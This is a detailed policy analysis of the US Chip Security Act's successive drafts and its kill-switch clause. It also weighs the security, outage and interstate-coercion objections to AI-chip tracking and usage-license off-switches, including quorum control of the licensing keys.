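This version had no clause about kill switches, but it could have led to a requirement for one. Within a year, the department had to study further mechanisms, including workload verification (checking what kind of computation a chip does) and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would include slowing a smuggled chip to 1% of its speed. If the Secretary of Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, the department had two years to require them. A willing secretary could therefore have imposed an off-switch within about three years, without another vote in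 Congress.

The July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* extended the first deadline to a year and listed several ways to comply. It also added a clause saying that the Act does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing (another name for a location lock).

By the end of August, Huizenga had drafted the bill as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) for that year's defense bill. The amendment dropped workload verification and changes to a chip's functionality from the study. One of the study's original aims had been to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, and the amendment narrowed this to detecting diversion. But the department still had to examine "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

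The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the committee's version as requiring security mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The estimate doesn't mention the kill-switch clause, but the clause was probably in this version too, because it appears in drafts from before and after the vote.

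Huizenga offered a longer version in June 2026 as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), again for the defense bill. The table compares the versions.

| Version | Accepted mechanisms | Study of further mechanisms | Kill-switch and geofencing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Any security mechanism that verifies location | Covers workload checks, changes to smuggled chips' functionality and other methods; Commerce must require what it finds appropriate | None |
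| Draft, July 2025 | Audits, company certifications, timed location checks, or other ways to verify location | Apparently drops workload checks and changes to functionality; keeps other methods | Act does not direct Commerce to require either |
| Defense amendment, August 2025 | Same as July | Covers tamper prevention and "any other method" against unauthorized use; Commerce must require any enhancements it identifies | Same as July |
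| Committee version, March 2026 | Audits, attestations or location trackers, among others | Reports to Congress on effectiveness; other details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Defense amendment, June 2026 | Audits, attestations, timed location checks, or other proof that nobody has diverted the chip | Same methods as August, but Commerce *may* require enhancements | Same as July |
| Final defense bill, December 2026 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Text not public as of December 4 | Text not public as of December 4 |

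The June text requires a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and no longer requires location verification specifically. An inspector who counts the chips at the data center can satisfy this requirement, as can a periodic statement by an American company that keeps secure control of them. A chip with no new features could therefore comply, so the bill may not lead even to reporting-only chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged", goes further than the text.

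The Commerce Department could also vary its requirements by region and buyer. It might accept a company's statement from a trusted country and ask for timed location checks where smuggling is more likely. The amendment would not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes, which favors features that a manufacturer can add through software or firmware.

### What the kill-switch clause does

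The clause governs how courts and officials read the rest of the Act. Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The Act would therefore not order the department to require an off-switch, but the clause does not forbid the department to require one or a manufacturer to build one.

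CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as "prohibiting" features that could disable a chip without due process. That is stronger than the wording of the July, August or June texts.

A future secretary who wanted usage licenses might try to use the gap, and it isn't obvious whether that would work. The June text lets the department require enhancements after its study, and the study covers any method the secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. The secretary could argue that a license check is such a method, and that the clause means only that Congress has not ordered one. A chipmaker would probably reply that Congress named kill switches because it did not want this law to lead to them, and that the enhancements are mainly meant to help detect diversion.

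It is also unclear why the drafters added the clause. It was in the July 2025 draft, before Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches that August, although the company could have objected privately. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga later said that the bill had benefited from "industry feedback" and the administration's technical assistance. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, but his statement does not connect it to this clause.

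### The defense bill of December 2026

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so legislators often attach other measures to it. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House had not endorsed the bill by then, and Beijing had denounced it.

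House and Senate leaders then agreed to put the Act in the final defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3, Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the Act and two related bills had changed very little, so the kill-switch clause probably survived. When she reported this, the final text was not yet public. Congress also still had to pass the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for the last half century.

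Scandals over alleged chip smuggling helped the bill. The committee approved it a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed for allegedly smuggling chips to China, but the company says it complies with export rules. Foster said the affair had increased his colleagues' support.

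### The dispute over whether tracking works

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible.

Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the only public source for this is a sponsor who wants the bill to pass.

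His account fits with a report from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The trade association could still be right that the requirements are untested, since engineers can be confident about building a feature that nobody has yet run on millions of chips in dozens of countries.

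Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay on Nvidia H100s. These demonstrations were small, and trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the test.

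Nvidia has since begun something close to that test with Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use the tool. It verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

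Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 of them would make up about 1.5% of the world's computing power as of May 2026. Still, this is far larger than a laboratory demonstration, and it makes the claim that tracking may be infeasible hard to defend when customers cooperate.

It is weaker evidence about customers who don't, since they can disconnect the chips or try to make them appear to be somewhere else. Even if the trade association is wrong about ordinary reliability, it may be right that nobody has tested tracking at scale against determined opponents. The site visits should help, since inspectors can count the chips and notice if any are missing.

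Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is big enough to need new rules. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and the media had found was insignificant compared to the computing capacity China already had. But investigators find only part of what smugglers move. Grunewald and Fist estimate, with great uncertainty, that about as many chips were smuggled in 2024 as one of that year's largest data centers held.

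### What tracking would cost

The bill lets companies choose from a list of accepted mechanisms, so the mechanisms' relative costs matter. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that timed location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considers them the hardest to evade. The cost advantage seems plausible for large numbers of chips, because a server can send the same challenge to every chip automatically, whereas auditors have to visit each site regularly.

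The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost the government $12 million through 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

CBO counts only one cost to industry, that of giving the department information on request, which it puts below $214 million a year. It leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms because conditions on an export license are not "mandates" under the budget law it applies. Supporters therefore cannot use this estimate to show that tracking would be cheap for Nvidia.

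### Why location was easier to agree on

The bureau has so few resources that it has found stopping smugglers almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A location requirement would show the bureau's staff which of thousands of shipments to investigate.

Exporters also stand to gain from tracking, which the bill's first version presented as a way to loosen export controls and send larger shipments to more countries. A feature that could shut down a customer's data center would make American chips harder to sell. The June text shows the drafters' concern about sales, as it lets the department notify Congress and then waive any requirement that places an "undue burden" on American competitiveness.

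These reasons help explain why a bill without an off-switch could win support from both parties and, eventually, some cooperation from Nvidia, but they don't show that Congress rejected off-switches. The committee did not choose between a tracking bill and a licensing bill, and eight representatives from both parties had backed the May 2025 version, which included a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Ted Lieu, one of the House bill's sponsors, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act for companies' AI systems a year later.

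The legislative record is a poor guide to what a treaty could contain, because Congress was setting conditions for chips outside the United States. None of the June text's requirements would apply to chips inside the country. A treaty would require American data centers to prove facts about their own chips to China, and no vote on this bill addressed whether Congress would accept that.

Some of the mechanisms would also be of little use between rivals. The Commerce Department might reasonably trust an American cloud company's statement that all its chips in Norway are accounted for, but China would have no reason to trust the same company's statement about its chips in Texas. Audits and timed location checks could still be useful, but China would want its own inspectors and servers involved.

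A treaty partner, unlike a foreign buyer, can also demand changes before it signs. It would probably object to an off-switch mainly because a rival could use it, whereas Nvidia worries about lost sales.

### Foster's license bill for 2027

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will help officials find a diverted chip but give them no way to turn it off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill under which advanced processors would need a license to operate. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting, Infobae reports. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Act left out.

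How much Foster's proposal would restrict a chip depends on what "connecting" means. If the chip checks its license only before joining a network, a smuggler might be able to use it offline. If it cannot compute at all without a current license, Foster is proposing a usage license of the kind Petrie designed, and the bill would have to specify who issues the licenses and how long each one lasts.

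Foster will be in a stronger position in the next Congress, as the Democrats are due to take control of the House on January 3, 2027. He expects strong political pressure on companies to verify where their chips are, but legislators may be more cautious about a feature that can stop a paying customer's chips. The technical case for an off-switch would also be harder to make, because Nvidia already has more than 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence, while Petrie's two license designs exist only on paper.

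## Sabotage, stolen keys and accidents: the security objections to off-switches

Any license bill from Foster will meet an objection that Nvidia published in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that built-in kill switches would make chips less secure for everyone who uses them. He was responding to American proposals for such switches and to a Chinese accusation, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*, that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology.

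Reber's argument has four premises: a built-in switch is a single point of failure, attackers will find and use it, owners cannot remove it, and customers will lose trust in a product that has one, even if nobody ever uses the switch.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. It published the statement in English and Chinese about a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over the H20, a chip the United States had recently approved for export to China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes. A Chinese buyer has little reason to want a chip that Washington might be able to turn off. The Standard reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero by August 2026, so this motive is weaker now, but buyers in other countries may be just as wary.

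### How well the four premises hold up

The claim about a single point of failure holds for the authorizer, the body that issues licenses. Petrie's later design puts thousands of security blocks in each chip, which makes the license check harder to bypass. But the blocks may all depend on the same authorizer, and if it fails, licenses never arrive and all the blocks stop, even for an honest owner.

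Nvidia's existing chips also depend on one critical secret, the key that signs their firmware, but they need it far less often than licensed chips might. If Nvidia lost that key, every chip it has sold would keep working on the firmware it already has, whereas a licensed chip might need a new signature every few days to keep running.

Reber's warning that attackers will find the switch applies more to a secret backdoor than to a license check. A secret backdoor is safe only until someone discovers it, but Petrie has published both of his designs, and to attack them, someone needs either the authorizer's private key or a mistake in the design. Mistakes are quite likely, and Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that security researchers found in ordinary processors. Petrie wants auditors and researchers with no ties to the chipmakers to look for flaws in his firmware design, and he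 wants rewards for anyone who reports one privately.

What an attacker could do with an off-switch depends on its type. Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison fits remote disablement, because someone who stole the signing key could send a stop command to every chip within reach. With a usage license, the chip needs a new authorization code at regular intervals to keep running. Someone who stole the key that signs those codes could authorize any chip to run but couldn't stop anyone else's.

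An off-switch works only if owners cannot remove it, since smugglers would be the first to do so. This means that honest owners cannot remove a faulty one either. A manufacturer can repair a license check in firmware with a signed update, but a design error in Petrie's hardwired blocks would remain for the life of the chip.

The claim about trust is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any flaw. Suspicion alone was enough for Chinese regulators to summon Nvidia over features that the company says its chips don't have. A buyer who fully trusts the cryptography might also fear that the government holding the key would use it to coerce them.

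### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and other communications while letting police listen in. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes how it worked and how he found its best-known flaw.

Two Clipper devices first agreed on a session key, the secret number that would encrypt their call. The chip then sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's own key. Two agencies each held a share of that chip's key. Police with authorization could obtain both shares and combine them to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

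To stop users from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. But it checked validity with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could try made-up fields until the chip accepted one. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but police who intercepted the field would find nothing useful in it.

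The flaw therefore helped users evade the government, but it didn't let outsiders listen to other people's calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes encryption backdoors, says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor, but Blaze's account does not support this. Reber's version, in which malicious parties could tamper with the software, also overstates the danger to users.

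A license check as weak as Clipper's checksum would accept a license that the owner had guessed. Petrie's main design uses digital signatures, which make guessing practically impossible. The blocks without cryptography are more vulnerable. Each license for such a block has to contain 50 digits of a secret number, and after five years of monthly licenses an attacker might know about half of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that guessing the rest would take 2^25 attempts, or about 34 million. With a one-second delay per attempt, the attempts would last roughly a year, compared with 18 hours for Clipper's checksum.

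Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. One fundamental problem was the database of users' keys, which would have grown with every device sold and attracted eavesdroppers. An authorizer that signs licenses needs far fewer secrets. A thief who copied its private key could run chips but not read anyone's data.

However, Petrie's blocks without cryptography would make the database necessary again, because the authorizer has to store a separate secret for each block. At 10,000 bits per block, a million chips with a thousand blocks each would require 1.25 terabytes of secrets. If the authorizer lost them, it could no longer license those blocks.

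Clipper is a weaker precedent for Reber's point about trust because its buyers had a cheap alternative. Encryption software was becoming almost free, while AT&T's Clipper telephone device, the only full product any company built around the system, cost over $1,000. A buyer who needs 100,000 AI chips has far fewer alternatives, although a government that distrusts American chips can at least consider Huawei's.

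### Stolen keys

A thief with the authorizer's private key can sign unlimited licenses for unauthorized chips. Honest owners would not notice, because their own licenses would keep arriving.

Petrie proposes keeping the key in a hardware security module and requiring a *quorum*, a minimum number of key holders who must sign before a license is valid. A thief would then have to steal several keys. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* gives two-thirds of the approved regulators as an example of a quorum.

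A security module makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computers that send requests to the module may still be able to get licenses signed. Officials would be unlikely to notice a few extra licenses if machines approved thousands a second. Requiring a quorum of signers helps only if the intruder has to break into each one separately. If all the signers run the same software, one flaw may be enough to get into all of them.

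Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Suppose a million chips use ten keys, one per batch of 100,000. A smuggler with 10,000 chips spread evenly across the batches could unlock only 1,000 with one stolen key. But a thief who had a whole batch and its key could do 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the batches would have to be much smaller to rule out a frontier training run. Smaller batches would be expensive in the hardwired design, because the key is part of the pattern the factory prints on the chip and each new key means changing it.

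After a theft, the authorizer cannot revoke a key hardwired into the chip. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could sign an update containing a new public key for lawful owners to install, but a smuggler would keep the old firmware and continue using forged licenses. In either design, chips that smugglers already have could stay unlocked permanently.

The manufacturer's firmware key needs the same protection. A thief who took it, or an employee who agreed to help, could produce firmware that never checks for a license, no matter how many regulators had to sign each license.

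### Destroyed keys

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorizer's key, no chip could get another license, and each would stop working when its allowance ran out. Petrie proposes guarding against this with encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security and certified security modules.

Every backup can also be stolen. Encrypting the backups helps, but somebody then has to protect the decryption key, and losing it makes the backups useless. A quorum involves a similar tradeoff. If any two of three signers can approve a license, the system survives the loss of one key, but losing two would stop every chip.

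The firmware design offers a way to recover because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chip loads before it checks for a license. The manufacturer could presumably sign an update with a replacement key even after the chips had stopped. This would make the manufacturer a backup authorizer.

Chips with a hardwired key have no such remedy. A designer could include a second public key and keep the matching private key in a vault for emergencies, but that would give thieves another target. Separate keys for each batch would limit the damage to one batch, which might still include every chip in a company's data center.

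### Cut connections and hostile insiders

A saboteur may be able to stop chips without using any keys. Cutting a data center's network connection would block licenses from reaching that site, and overloading the authorizer's servers would affect every site at once. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days and backup delivery routes, such as couriers. These would work well against an accident that engineers can repair in an afternoon. But a determined attacker could keep disrupting the servers until the licenses ran out, and backup routes wouldn't help if the authorizer couldn't sign new ones.

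The firmware paper proposes that the regulator approve licenses and the chipmakers distribute them from their existing servers. Petrie wants the two jobs separate because a chipmaker might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. But a failure at either the regulator or the chipmaker could then delay licenses. The regulator could reduce this risk by also publishing the licenses somewhere else. They don't need to be secret, because each one works only on the chip it names.

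A hostile insider might withhold licenses even when the keys and network were working. If each license needed approval from all three signers, any one of them could block it. If it needed only two of the three, a single signer could neither block a license nor issue one alone. But an insider in the office that receives applications might deliberately lose a customer's paperwork. The customer would probably mistake this for a network fault at first. A few spare licenses would give managers time to investigate, unless the managers were acting on a government's orders.

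### A faulty update that stopped machines worldwide

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, and Windows machines that received it crashed. The update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all those running Windows, according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. Even so, Gatwick Airport warned passengers of delays. Microsoft stressed in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it was not a Microsoft incident. A license authorizer would likewise be an outside organization whose mistakes could stop another company's machines.

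CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, but this didn't revive the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (installed copies of its software) were online again by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the accident. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back online by each date must have been lower.

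Faulty license firmware could cause a similar accident. If an update rejected valid licenses as forgeries, each chip would stop the next time it checked one. Rollback protection might then prevent the owner from returning to the version that worked. A manufacturer could send each update to a few chips first, and wait several weeks before blocking the old version. But during those weeks, smugglers could still exploit any flaw in the old version.

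The computers that were offline during those 78 minutes escaped the faulty update. With usage licenses, being offline would eventually stop the chip.

### License length and repair time

If the license service failed, chips would stop gradually as their licenses ran out. Suppose the chips run continuously, their renewal dates are evenly spread, and each chip gets a new license only when the old one runs out. If a license lasts *L* days and the repair takes *R* days, the share of chips that stop is *R*/*L*, up to 100%. If each chip also holds one spare license, none stop during the first *L* days, and the share that stop after that is (*R* − *L*)/*L*, again up to 100%.

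The table shows how many of the 100,000 chips stop before the service returns. The repair times of 78 minutes and ten days come from the CrowdStrike accident.

| License length | Spare licenses per chip | 78-minute repair | 3-day repair | 10-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | 5,400 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 day | One | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 7 days | None | 770 | 42,900 | 100,000 |
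| 7 days | One | 0 | 0 | 42,900 |
| 30 days | None | 180 | 10,000 | 33,300 |
| 30 days | One | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With seven-day licenses, a three-day outage stops almost half the chips. Giving each chip one spare license prevents those losses, but it also lets a chip run for up to a week longer after a regulator decides to stop it.

The number of stopped chips may understate the disruption. Losing even 770 chips could interrupt a large training run until engineers rearranged the work. If a site renewed all its licenses on the same day, an outage would stop either every chip or none. With seven-day licenses and no spares, a three-day outage starting at a random time would have a three-in-seven chance of stopping them all.

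In Petrie's hardwired design, chips cannot restart without new licenses, so even a brief power cut during the outage would stop all 100,000 chips.

### Do reporting-only chips escape the objection?

An outage cannot stop a reporting-only chip. Other states might suspect its owner of hiding something, but the owner would still have the computing power while everyone sorted out the problem.

Stolen keys are still dangerous. They allow false reports, and a thief who steals the manufacturer's firmware key can also sign firmware that disables the chip. The thief would then have to get that firmware installed, which is harder if the owner can examine and refuse updates. Chips with secure boot but no governance features face the same danger.

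The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in its analysis of the Chip Security Act that location features would create new vulnerabilities. It warns that a hacker who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where government and military chips are, or use the feature to get in and disable them. Older chips could keep such flaws for years. The group also objects to the kill switch that it thinks would follow from the study in the bill's first version, but Congress could require location checks without a kill switch.

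The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, replies that timed location checks need only a software update. The software would run under the owner's control and use Nvidia's existing secure attestation channels. It would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and it could not monitor the chip's work or slow it down. The exporting company would keep the data and notify the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

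Reporting-only software isn't supposed to shut down chips, but a faulty version could, just as CrowdStrike's software shut down computers it was not meant to. The risk depends largely on how much access the software has. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, relies on a program that only reads data and doesn't change a server's settings, and Nvidia publishes the source code so customers can check what it collects. A bug in such a program should do less damage than a bug in firmware. However, a dishonest owner could fake its reports more easily, because it runs on a server the owner controls. Moving the check deeper into the chip would make it harder to fake but could make its failures more serious.

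The Action Fund supports its case with Reber's remark that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, but it leaves out the first word of his phrase, "optional." A location check required by law would not be optional, even if the owner installed it. Nvidia has since weakened this distinction itself, because its Fleet Intelligence service, introduced as optional, is now compulsory for some overseas cloud providers.

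### Leaked information and lost computing

The most likely harm from a failed reporting feature is a leak, whereas a failed off-switch can stop the chips from working. Reber points out that Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Most of these machines probably don't contain the data-center chips that Petrie wants to license, but a hospital might rent such chips to analyze its scans. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is right that lives could be at risk if the chips in a system like this stopped and there was no backup.

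Leaks usually do less immediate damage than shutdowns, but a rival that has copied a secret keeps it, whereas stopped chips can run again once licenses arrive. How much a leak matters depends on what the reports contain. A location accurate to 50 miles only narrows the search to about 7,850 square miles, and a data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide anyway. An intelligence agency might still worry about revealing where its own chips are, but the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let it choose an on-site audit instead.

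Records of what the chips are doing are more sensitive than records of where they are. Fleet Intelligence collects data on servers, GPUs and the connections between them, and someone who stole it might be able to work out when a company was training a large model. A treaty on AI training would need at least some such data, because location alone can't show whether a state has exceeded a limit on computation. Leaks would therefore be a bigger problem for a treaty than for export controls, unless the chips could prove they were within the limit without revealing the records.

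## Coercion between states and shared control of the keys

An authorizer can do harm by refusing to sign, even without any theft, accident or flaw. Suppose a country's banks, hospitals and factories ran on AI chips that needed a foreign government's signature every week. In a dispute over tariffs or territory, that government could threaten to withhold its signature, and the threat alone might win a concession.

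Governments can already apply pressure by refusing to sell chips, but this works slowly. A country that replaces its chips after five years and has equal numbers of every age would lose less than 1% of them in the two weeks after a sales ban. If the same chips ran on weekly licenses and never held more than two weeks' allowance, refusing to issue new licenses would stop all of them within two weeks. This would also cost the issuer little at first. Petrie and colleagues observe that whoever sets the rules for a chip can exert great power over its use very cheaply.

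A government that used licenses to shut off another country's chips might suffer for it later, because foreign customers would look for other suppliers and the victim could retaliate. Those risks may be enough to deter a total shutdown, but the government could also delay one company's license renewals for a few days and blame the paperwork.

Owners could lose the use of their chips even if they had kept every condition of the original sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes licenses to prevent dangerous training runs, but it would also let the authority refuse to renew a license because the chip had come under new export controls.

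### The summons over the H20

China raised this fear officially on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export restrictions, but the US government still blocked its sale to China in April 2025. Nvidia expected the block to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The government lifted it about two weeks before the summons.

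TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) carries the regulator's statement in English. The regulator said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, presumably a reference to the Chip Security Act. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents.

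Nvidia denied having backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" its chips, Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). Days later, Nvidia published its longer statement against kill switches.

The regulator neither named the experts nor described how the shutdown would work, so its statement is not evidence that the H20 had an off-switch. The suspicion had some basis in American politics, since Representative Foster had proposed that spring to keep unlicensed chips from starting. Outsiders could not easily check Nvidia's denial, and even if it was true, a later firmware update could add a license check.

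Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They said on August 12 that the notices had gone out over the previous few weeks, so some may have been sent before the summons.

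The restrictions later spread to other products. In May 2026 Chinese customs banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that AI developers had also been using, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Beijing was also still blocking its AI companies from buying Nvidia's more powerful H200, although President Trump had approved the chip for export in late 2025.

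Fear of a remote shutdown would explain why the guidance was strictest for government work, but it is a less convincing reason for banning a gaming card. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security allegation helps with that whether or not officials believe it. The H20 affair therefore shows that a state can cite the mere possibility of an off-switch as a reason to reject foreign chips, but it does not show how much that fear influenced Beijing.

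China also depends on American chips through the computing power its companies rent abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reported in November that China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington enforced new limits on remote access to AI chips. A cloud company can cut off a foreign customer at once without any special features in the chips.

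### Fighter jets and lithography machines

A similar rumor concerns the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allied air forces fly. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, Europeans began to ask whether Washington could disable their jets with a kill switch. A spokesman for the German defense company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the kill switch was more than a rumor but offered no proof. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program replied that there was no kill switch.

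Foreign operators of the F-35 fighter jet depend heavily on the United States, whether or not the jet has an off-switch. They rely on American logistics software and a shared pool of spare parts owned by the US Defense Department. Most also rely on laboratories in the United States for the data files that help the jet recognize enemy radars. A country that lost this support could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working jets and older data. Washington has also shown that it will exclude an ally. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the program because Turkey had bought Russian air defenses, and it kept the jets built for Turkey.

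Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines at TSMC in Taiwan if China invaded, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company confirmed it at the time.

Here too, the dependence on foreign suppliers is better documented than the off-switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate, because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. An invader who captured the machines intact would still need those suppliers.

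TSMC might welcome an off-switch that only an invader would trigger, whereas an air force worries that its own supplier will use one. In both cases, the known way to apply pressure is to withhold parts, data and maintenance, which takes time to have an effect. A usage license would openly give its issuer the power to shut chips down within days, whereas people only suspect that such a power exists in these two cases.

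### What a quorum changes

The main reply to the coercion argument is that no single government should hold the key. Requiring a quorum of *k* out of *n* key holders to sign can protect the key from thieves, but when the holders are states, the choice of *k* also determines who can threaten whom.

Any *k* holders can keep the chips running, because their signatures are enough. To stop the chips, enough holders have to refuse that fewer than *k* remain. If *r* of them refuse, *n* − *r* remain, so the chips stop when *n* − *r* is less than *k*. The smallest number of refusals that achieves this is *n* − *k* + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block a decision as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If two of three holders must sign, one refusal still leaves two who can.)

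The number of holders needed to keep the chips running and the number needed to stop them always add up to *n* + 1. If one more signature is required, keeping the chips running therefore takes one more holder's agreement, and stopping them takes one fewer refusal. The table shows the results for three blocs with one key each.

| Signatures needed | Who can keep chips running | Who can stop chips | Position of a single bloc |
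|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one bloc | All three together | It can always license its own chips |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs | It needs one partner, and the other two can stop its chips |
| 3 of 3 | All three together | Any one bloc | Either of the others can stop its chips |

Requiring two of three blocs to agree prevents any one bloc from shutting down another's chips or licensing a forbidden training run alone, so it seems a reasonable compromise. However, it protects a bloc only if the other two are independent of each other. Two close allies could together stop the third bloc's chips whenever they liked. Similarly, a quorum of 11 out of 20 states would offer China little protection if 11 of them were American allies.

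Aarne and Petrie expect major states to see this danger and to each insist on enough votes to block new rules on its own. Such a veto protects its holder from unwelcome restrictions, but a veto over license renewals also lets one state stop everyone else's chips by refusing to renew.

### Why two rivals have no middle option

Two rival states that share control of the keys must require either one signature or both, since a compromise such as two of three needs a third party. If one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips, so neither restrains the other. If both are required, either state can shut down the other's chips by withholding its signature.

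Giving the states different numbers of votes doesn't help. If a state has enough votes to license its own chips, its rival has no control over them. Otherwise, the rival can stop the chips by refusing to approve the license. Unequal votes only add the possibility that one state can license its own chips while the other depends on its rival's approval, and the dependent state would be very unlikely to agree to that.

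The rivals could give a third key to a neutral body and require any two of the three signatures. Each rival would then need either the other or the neutral body to agree, and the neutral body would decide every dispute. This works if both sides trust the neutral body. Petrie and colleagues consider such a body extremely difficult to find or create, and they propose flexHEG partly as a substitute for one.

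Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so that disabling somebody's chips would require all of those states to refuse. This would protect each state from coercion while still allowing them to cut off a terrorist group or smuggling ring that none of them wanted to help.

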